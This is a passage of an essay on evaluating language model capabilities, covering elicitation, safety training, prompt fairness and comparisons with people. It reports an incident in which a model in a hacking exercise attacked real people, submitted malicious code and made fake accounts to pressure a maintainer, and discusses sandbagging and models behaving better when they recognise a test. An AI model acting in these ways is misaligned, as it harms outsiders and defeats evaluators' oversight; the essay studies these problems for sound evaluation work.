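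A model that answers 62 when asked for 28 + 34 in base 9 may only have missed the instruction about the base, and a clearer prompt would show this. If it still makes mistakes with a clear prompt, but only when it has to carry, it is more likely to be unable to do the task. When a model refuses a task, the evaluator can test the same skill for a different purpose. A model may refuse to write a program that secretly copies a stranger's files but readily write one that backs up the user's own, which requires many of the same steps.

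Deliberate underperformance is the hardest cause of failure to identify. One sign is a score below what guessing would give. On 100 four-option questions, a guesser gets 25 right on average, with a standard error of about 4.3, so a model that gets only 10 right must have some information about which answers are correct. It may not be failing on purpose, though, because relying on a shortcut can also produce a score below chance. BERT, for example, scored far below chance on the HANS questions where word overlap gave the wrong answer. A score near 25 doesn't rule out deliberate underperformance either, since a model could aim for the score that guessing would give.

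Harding and Sharadin's behavioural test does not solve this problem. A model that adds ten to every total passes the test whether it does so deliberately or by mistake, so its answers count as attempts at addition. Under their protocol, the evaluator would then conclude that the model cannot add, unless they found conditions in which it answered correctly. A better test would vary the model's reason to fail. The evaluator could tell the model in one version of the prompt that a high score will delay its release, and in another that the score will have no effect. Of the four explanations in the table, only deliberate underperformance clearly predicts a lower score in the first version. Equal scores would be weaker evidence against deliberate underperformance, because the model might not believe the prompt or might have some other reason to do badly.

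### Does safety training remove an ability?

Many refusals come from reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as rewards for training the first model further. Harding and Sharadin give reasons to think this training leaves most abilities intact. It updates the parameters far less than the original training did, and the usual methods penalise large shifts in the model's outputs. Further fine-tuning easily undoes it, even unintentionally, and some prompts bypass it.

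On their view, safety training mostly changes whether a model attempts a task. If we count only successes that come from attempts, then

P(success) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

and safety training lowers the first factor. This affects how evaluators should interpret 300 failures:

- If all 300 are refusals, the model attempts the task less than 1% of the time, and the test gives no information about how often an attempt would succeed.
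- If 270 are refusals and 30 are failed attempts, attempts succeed less than about 10% of the time.
- If all 300 are failed attempts, attempts succeed less than 1% of the time.

Only the third result is much evidence that the model cannot do the task, but a company that cares only about what its customers will see may be satisfied with any of them.

Harding and Sharadin's reasons may not apply to every kind of safety training. On programming tasks in *The Elicitation Game*, prompting could not undo the effects of circuit-breaking training, but fine-tuning could. For someone who can only write prompts, such training may therefore have removed the ability in practice.

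Training also seems to have removed the ability in Harding and Sharadin's hard case, the model that never attempts hate speech whatever the prompt. But "never" is not literally true of a model that samples from its full output distribution, because the formula that turns the network's scores into probabilities gives every token, and therefore every text, a probability above zero. That probability may be far too small to matter. Their proposal to measure how available an action is by its probability suits this case well, because we can then ask how unlikely the hate speech is rather than whether the model could ever produce it.

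An evaluator who can see the network's scores can calculate the probability of a particular text without waiting for the model to produce it, even when that probability is much smaller than 3/n. The probability of one hateful text is only a lower limit on the probability of hate speech, because the model could produce hate speech in many other words.

### Measuring a propensity by changing the facts

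Small changes to the context can also show what a model tends to do when it could do something else. UK AISI used such changes to investigate an incident in its own tests. In July 2026, it gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a hacking exercise in a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access and its cybersecurity safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

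Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as "personas" in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this mistake explained the attack. The researchers summarised the original run up to just before the model submitted the malicious code, and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They added up to 16 clarifications, for instance that the maintainer was outside the exercise and that the attack would affect real people. The model continued from each summary for up to 50 turns, while a simulator with no internet access generated the results of its actions.

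If Mythos 5 attacked only because it lacked these facts, adding them should have made it stop. With all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs, counting runs where it only prepared a harmful action. The reasoning behind the 3/n limit also applies when every run succeeds, so the attack rate from this summary was probably above 89%. Unlike the facts, a direct instruction had a large effect. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs (12%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 31%).

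When Järviniemi and colleagues asked the model directly, it needed about four clarifications to answer more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Its failure to stop was therefore not simply an inability to recognise the harm. However, it may have noticed the harm only because it was asked. For other models, the wording of the question also mattered. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. When the question was whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

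These attack rates also apply only to a model already partway through an attack. For a broader test, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 simulated hacking exercises, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts to solve it. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main explanation in its written reasoning when it did not.

| | Runs | Tried to deliver | Main reason for stopping |
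|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

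The two models' zero rates probably have different causes. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met or expected obstacles, so its rate might rise if the attack were easier. Removing the obstacles should make less difference to Claude Opus 5.5's rate. An evaluator could test this by letting both models open an account without the usual checks. Such obstacles are weak protection anyway. In the original incident, GitHub suspended two of Mythos 5's fake accounts at once, but the third one worked.

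The zeros are also weaker evidence than they would be if all the runs were independent. In that case, the limits would be 0.6% for GPT-5.5 and 1% for Claude Opus 5.5. If repeated runs of an exercise add no information, both limits are 3%. Claude Opus 4.8's 8% may also be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs filled the model's context before reaching the turn limit.

### When a model recognises the test

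The newer Anthropic models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they also wrote much more often that they might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, signs of a test are part of the background conditions, and results from tests may not apply to ordinary use. Suppose a model recognises a share r of the runs as tests and always behaves well in those. After n runs without an attack, only the other n(1 − r) runs are informative, and the limit on its attack rate when it does not recognise a test is about

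3 / (n(1 − r))

Suppose a model suppresses a behaviour whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of 300 runs. Only the other 60 runs are informative, so if the behaviour never appears, the 95% upper bound on its rate in unrecognised runs is about 5% instead of 1%. If the model recognises every run, the test gives no information about what it does elsewhere. The same calculation applies to a dangerous capability that a model hides in this way.

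It's hard to know r. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, but when the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers mentioned testing alignment. The question may have prompted some of these answers, but a model can also recognise a test without writing that it has.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that thinks nobody is real may attack when it otherwise would not. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% figure is difficult to interpret. Anthropic had a similar problem when it simulated another incident involving Mythos 5. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about applying the results to the real world.

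However, evaluators should not dismiss such results, because a model that attacks whenever it believes its target is simulated is dangerous if it sometimes mistakes real targets for simulated ones. Mythos 5 called real people simulated during the original incident. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite an OpenAI finding that models showed signs of believing they were in a simulation 0.76% of the time during real internal use.

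An evaluator can also vary the signs that a prompt is a test. The same query, with the same success criterion, could appear once in an obvious exam format and once in a conversation copied from ordinary use. If the scores differ, the evaluator should report both. Matching scores are reassuring only if the second version was realistic enough that the model did not recognize it as a test.

### How to state a claim of inability

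Nobody can test every condition, so a claim that a model cannot do a task is defensible only if it includes what the evaluator tried and how close the model came to succeeding. The table gives invented examples for a test in which the model had to take control of a simulated network and failed in all 300 runs.

| Part of the claim | Example | Doubt that it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 60 wordings, half by security experts and half from an automated search | The prompts were poor or too similar |
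| Attempts | 290 attempts and 10 refusals | The model could have done it but declined |
| Effort | 50 million tokens per run, and six weeks of work on prompts and tools | Someone more patient would succeed |
| Access | Fine-tuning, and a version without safety training | The evaluator had only a chat window |
| Check on the method | The same method recovered 90% of a similar skill that researchers had hidden | The method misses hidden capabilities |
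| Margin | No run got past the fourth of ten steps | The model nearly succeeded |

Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring how hard a capability is to draw out by the amount of computing needed to fine-tune a model to do the task, which makes effort easier to compare. An evaluator could then report, for example, that a model still failed after fine-tuning with 1% of the computing used in its original training. They treat the fine-tuned model as a new model, so its successes and failures are only indirect evidence about the original one. Its failures also depend on how good the training data were.

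A model can be close to succeeding at a task and still fail every time. If a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, independently, it completes the whole task about once in 1,000 runs. An evaluator who ran it 300 times would see no successes about 75% of the time. If a better scaffold raised the success rate on each step to 80%, the model would complete the task in 11% of runs. An evaluator can check for this by scoring each step or by starting the model partway through the task. If the model still fails with nine of the ten steps already done, it is much further from success than the 300 failures alone could show.

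A safety margin measured with one token budget may disappear with a larger one. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, more tokens lengthened the best models' 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. A developer who had tested only with the smaller budget and claimed that its model was safely below a danger threshold of 8 hours would have been wrong, because the larger budget put the model well above that threshold.

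### Can limited capability support a safety conclusion?

Companies argue that their models are safe because the models can't cause a catastrophe. This argument is attractive because the company doesn't need to know what a model would choose to do. One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The company also lists as a limitation that those capabilities might be stronger than it believes.

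Anthropic concluded in its Risk Report that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

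The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact the text, though it made no redactions. After seeing examples that were missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Their reasoning is sound if the evidence of limited capability is good, but that evidence depends partly on the models' alignment, because a misaligned model might underperform on the tests meant to show it is harmless. An evaluator who relies on those tests must therefore show that the model was trying, or that fine-tuning would have revealed the capability anyway. This is easier than showing that the model is aligned in every situation, because it concerns only a limited set of tests, but it still requires evidence about what the model tends to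 do.

The tests must also be hard enough for the models to fail. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the document, notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the tests to measure their limits. Such tests can show that a model has a capability but can't support a claim that it lacks one. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could still judge the risk low because the threshold is meant to lie below the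 level at which a catastrophe becomes likely, but if the models had crossed it, the margin was smaller than Anthropic had thought.

Any such margin shrinks as developers release better models. Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a fourfold margin would be gone in about seven months. Anthropic could then no longer rely on limited capability and would need stronger evidence about its safeguards and its models' alignment, the areas where Jurkovic and colleagues found its case weakest.

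## How can two models be compared fairly?

An evaluator who wants to know which of two models is better at a task can give both the same prompts, look for the prompt that suits each model best, or put equal effort into finding a good prompt for each. Which model scores higher can depend on the method used.

In the earlier example, model A got 90% right with one of ten templates and 40% with the other nine, while model B got 60% with all ten. If the evaluator picks one template at random and uses it for both models, B scores higher nine times out of ten. If each model gets its best template, A scores higher, by 90% to 60%. If the evaluator tries k different templates at random on each model and keeps the best result, A has a k/10 chance of getting its good template, so its expected score is (40 + 5k)%. That is 55% with three tries and 65% with five. With four tries, both models average 60%,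 though B still scores higher in 60% of such comparisons.

### The case for identical prompts

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) introduced HELM, which tests many models under the same conditions. Before HELM, the average model had results for only 17.9% of HELM's 16 core sets of problems, and some prominent models had no test in common. Liang and colleagues raised that average to 96% by running 30 models themselves, with the same prompts for each.

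Liang and colleagues treat prompts as "user behavior" and want developers to build models that respond well to the plain requests most people type, without "model-specific incantations". *VHELM* (2024), a version of their benchmark for models that also take images, uses prompts without worked examples because that is how laypeople most often write them.

Using identical prompts also saves money and computing time. HELM's 4,939 runs cost about $38,000 in fees for commercial models and used 19,500 GPU hours for the rest. Trying 20 prompts in each run would have multiplied both by roughly 20.

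A shared prompt also stops anyone from favouring one model by working harder on its prompt. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined this problem for embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that programs can compare their meanings. One leaderboard for these models lets developers supply their own prompts. The paper found that giving one model its best prompt and leaving the others with their defaults meaningfully changed the ranking.

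However, the same prompt can hinder one model much more than another. In HELM's own tests, the model OPT scored 79.1% on HellaSwag, the test of sensible endings, when each ending came in a separate prompt without examples. It scored 30.2%, little better than guessing, when the endings appeared together in one prompt, after five worked examples. The format that gave the highest accuracy also differed between models, so no single format would have been neutral. T0++ also received five examples, although its developers had designed it to work without any. Liang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend that developers state how their models should be tested.

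### The case for each model's best prompt

Harding and Sharadin argue that testing models under identical conditions does not make a comparison fair. Suppose Kevin's colleague Elyna can also detect forged vases, but only while humming show tunes. Testing both of them in silence would treat them alike but hide her ability. Models differ in architecture and training, so the same conditions are unlikely to hold them all back equally. Harding and Sharadin would therefore compare models under the conditions in which each does best, counting only attempts at the task.

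In reply to HELM, they apply their distinction between what a model can do and what users can do with it, and argue that "user behavior" is a good reason for identical prompts only if the question is about users. This seems right, but HELM's policy still makes sense for a company that will release a model to the public. An engineer who writes one fixed prompt for a product can fit it to the model, so the best-prompt score is more useful to them. Regular users fall somewhere in between, because they gradually learn what works with their model.

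The best-prompt policy is hard to follow in practice because nobody knows any model's best prompt. Evaluators can only compare models using the best prompts they have found, so a model may win because someone searched harder for its prompt.

### How should effort be counted?

If an evaluator tries more prompts on one model than on another, that model can appear better even when the two are equal. Suppose all the prompts are equally good, and the evaluator tries five on one model and 100 on the other, scoring each prompt on 100 questions. By the earlier calculation, the evaluator would on average report a seven-point lead for the second model, entirely due to luck. Scoring the chosen prompts on new questions removes the luck, but if prompts differ in quality, the evaluator is still more likely to have found a good one for the model with the longer search.

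Software can run the same search for a better prompt for each model. *Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2026) did this for five unnamed models from 2024. GPT-4o criticised each model's prompt and suggested up to 24 revisions, and the program kept a revision only if it raised the score on a separate set of questions. A closed commercial model was best at the GSM8K maths problems with the original prompts, but an open model with only 8 billion parameters was best after the search.

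They measured the overall change in ranking with Kendall's τ, which compares the models two at a time:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reverse order) / all pairs

Across eight sets of problems, τ between the original and new rankings averaged 0.23. With five models, this means that about six of the ten pairs kept their order on average, compared with five expected by chance. Some of the reordering is probably noise, because Sadjoli and colleagues ran each search only once. Also, on one of the tests where the order changed almost at random, the models were already very good, so small differences could decide their ranks.

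Sadjoli and colleagues' results also show that using the same procedure for every model may not give each an equal chance. In a second experiment, which searched for worked examples as well as instructions, the program found nothing new for one model on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. GPT-4o may also write better prompts for some models than for others, and they did not try another critic.

Prompt optimization can also change the ranking of newer models. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested eight models on 559 chess puzzles with six search methods, running each condition three times. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite scored below two models, Luna and Muse, before the search and above both after it. Gemini 3.5 Flash guided the searches, which may have given Flash Lite an advantage because the two models are related. All 141 searches and 24 baseline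 tests together cost around $800, or about $5 each, so cost is not a strong reason to skip the search on a test of this size. But the new prompts made every model except one more expensive to run, which a comparison of accuracy alone would miss.

A short prompt search may be enough for many purposes. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) started from HELM's prompts and tried several structured versions, which raised scores by 6% on average and changed the rankings on five of seven benchmarks. Asking for step-by-step reasoning gave the largest improvement relative to the resources it used, and more elaborate searches added less.

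"Equal effort" still needs a unit, and each unit favours a different kind of model.

| What the evaluator holds equal | Which model benefits |
|---|---|
| Number of prompts tried | One that is expensive to run, because its cost doesn't count |
| Money | A cheap one, which gets more tries |
| Tokens | One that gives short answers |
| Hours of expert work | One that the experts already know well |

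With $100, an evaluator can try 100 prompts on a model that costs $1 per trial but only ten on a model that costs $10. Hours of work are the hardest to count, because much of the work happened before the test began. For example, Anthropic advises users to structure prompts for Claude with XML tags (labels that mark where each part begins and ends). An evaluator who has read that advice has already done some of the work of learning to prompt Claude.

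I don't think any of these units is right for every purpose. Money makes sense for a buyer, while hours of expert work make sense for someone worried about misuse by amateurs. It is safer to plot each model's score against effort and see whether the curves cross, as those of A and B do at four templates. If they cross, the winner depends on the budget, and the evaluator should report the level of effort at which they cross.

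To check the searches with little extra compute, each model can be run with the best prompt found for the other. If model A does better with model B's prompt than with its own, the search for A missed a better prompt.

### Extra demands of the test

A test often requires skills besides the one it is meant to measure, such as following an answer format. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, took this idea from research on children. Babies of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word, so a test that required speech would miss what they know.

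Hu and Frank suspected that such demands would hurt weaker models most. They tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using an easier and a harder format for each of four abilities. For grammar, in the easier format, they compared the probabilities a model gave to "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the harder format, they showed the model both sentences and asked which was more grammatical, requiring the answer "1" or "2". Both formats test whether the model distinguishes good grammar from bad, but the harder one also requires it to understand a question about grammar and match its answer to a number.

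For three of the abilities, they measured the effect of the format by the difference in log odds, where p is accuracy:

demand gap = ln(p_easy / (1 − p_easy)) − ln(p_hard / (1 − p_hard))

Suppose a small model scores 70% in the easier format and 55% in the harder one, while a large model scores 95% and 92%. Their demand gaps are 0.65 and 0.50. The large model leads by 25 points in the easier format and by 37 in the harder one. An evaluator who used only the harder format would therefore exaggerate the large model's advantage in grammar.

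The gap was significantly smaller in larger models for grammar, for predicting the last word of a passage and for completing patterns of digits. The grammar result was only just significant (p = 0.046), and in one family of models, Pythia, size made little difference. Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten points during its training, and its abilities showed up earlier in the easier formats.

The result for digit patterns is harder to interpret. The easier format offered a choice among fixed answers, while the harder one required the model to write the digits. A model with no ability would sometimes choose correctly by luck but would almost never write the right digits, and the demand gap doesn't correct for guessing. Guessing can't explain the grammar result, because both formats offered two options.

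The fourth ability was resisting a tempting wrong answer. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but many people say $3. The interaction with size was not significant for this ability, and the larger models strongly preferred the tempting answer.

These were all base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, so they probably did much worse on the harder formats than a current chatbot would. For models that do follow instructions, comparing probabilities can be the worse method, as Hua and colleagues found with Gemma-2. An evaluator comparing a base model with a chatbot may therefore need a different format for each.

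Too little computation can also hide an ability. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a model that can repeat part of its internal processing before answering. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". The model preferred "jars" after few repetitions, but preferred the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. Giving two models the same low limit on processing will therefore favour the one that needs less, even if the other would do better with more.

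### Comparing models with people

Comparisons with people raise the same problems, and researchers often give people help that they don't give to models. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute over sentences such as "The dogs that the boy near the cars likes bark", in which "likes" must agree with "boy" and "bark" with "dogs". Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people handled difficult sentences like these better than language models did. Lampinen pointed out in 2023 that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got no explanation of the task. When he put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than those the people had seen.

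Lampinen's version is the fairer comparison because both the models and the people had help, and both may have learned something from it. It would be fairer still to measure how quickly each improves, since a few examples in a prompt and a training session are not obviously equal amounts of help.

Psychologists also commonly include attention checks, which are easy questions that show whether a participant is reading, and drop the people who fail them. Suppose 80% of participants score 95% on a test with two options per question and the rest click at random. The average is 86% for everyone and 95% without the random clickers. An evaluator who uses the 95% figure but counts a model's refusals and badly formatted answers as errors is penalising the model for not attempting the task while excusing people for the same thing. The evaluator should apply the same rule to people and the model, or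 report both averages.

The choice of participants also matters. On HANS, the test of sentence pairs, a model that scored 85% would do better than the online workers but worse than the language experts.

Mistakes are also excused more often in people than in models. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses what the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation", the habit of judging other minds against an inflated idea of human competence. For grammar, this could mean requiring near-perfect scores from a model while dismissing people's mistakes as slips. *Deflating Deflationism* gives a similar example about probability. People sometimes judge two things more likely to be true together than one of them alone, which is impossible, but psychologists don't conclude that people can't judge such probabilities.

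Millière and Rathkopf warn against assuming that a model's failure always shows a lack of the ability being tested, because an extra demand in the task may be the cause. Such a demand is easy to miss if it is trivial for people. For example, models did as well as people on analogy puzzles such as "abc is to abd as ijk is to what?", but they did worse when Lewis and Mitchell changed the order of the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles required counting positions in the alphabet, which models did badly without a tool such as a program. People have to keep track of positions too, but they can look back at the printed alphabet.

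An evaluator could test this reply by numbering the letters for both groups. If the models' performance recovered, counting was probably the obstacle, but if they still failed, the reply would be much weaker.

The other mistake is to dismiss a model's success because its method differs from the one people use. Millière and Rathkopf would say that a model can add if it adds correctly by an unfamiliar but general method. They consider the objection that human thinking is the only proper standard, since people are the only undisputed example of thinking in language and models learn from human text. They accept human thinking as a starting point for research, but not as a condition that a model must meet. This seems right for comparisons of capability, because a different method matters only if it fails on cases that the human method handles, and an evaluator can look for those cases directly.

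### What a comparison should disclose

A bare statement that one model beat another leaves out most of what a reader needs. Suppose an evaluator publishes these invented results for models C and D, each tested on 1,000 questions that played no part in choosing the prompts:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Shared plain prompt | 71% | 66% |
| Best of 20 prompts, from the same search program | 78% | 80% |
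| The other model's best prompt | 75% | 74% |
| Cost of the search | $100 | $300 |

C's five-point lead with the plain prompt is about 2.4 standard errors if the two models' errors are independent, so it is probably real. D's two-point lead after the search is only about one standard error and could easily be luck. Each model did better with its own prompt than with the other's, so there is no sign that either search missed something obvious. D's search also cost three times as much as C's, and a budget of $100 for each model would have given D only about seven tries.

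The evaluator should also publish the prompts and say who wrote them, because someone may have developed the "shared" prompt while testing C. The evaluator should report separate counts of each model's refusals, badly formatted answers, tokens used and money spent. If the comparison includes people, readers need to know who they were, what instructions and practice they had, how much time they were given, and how many the researchers excluded and why.
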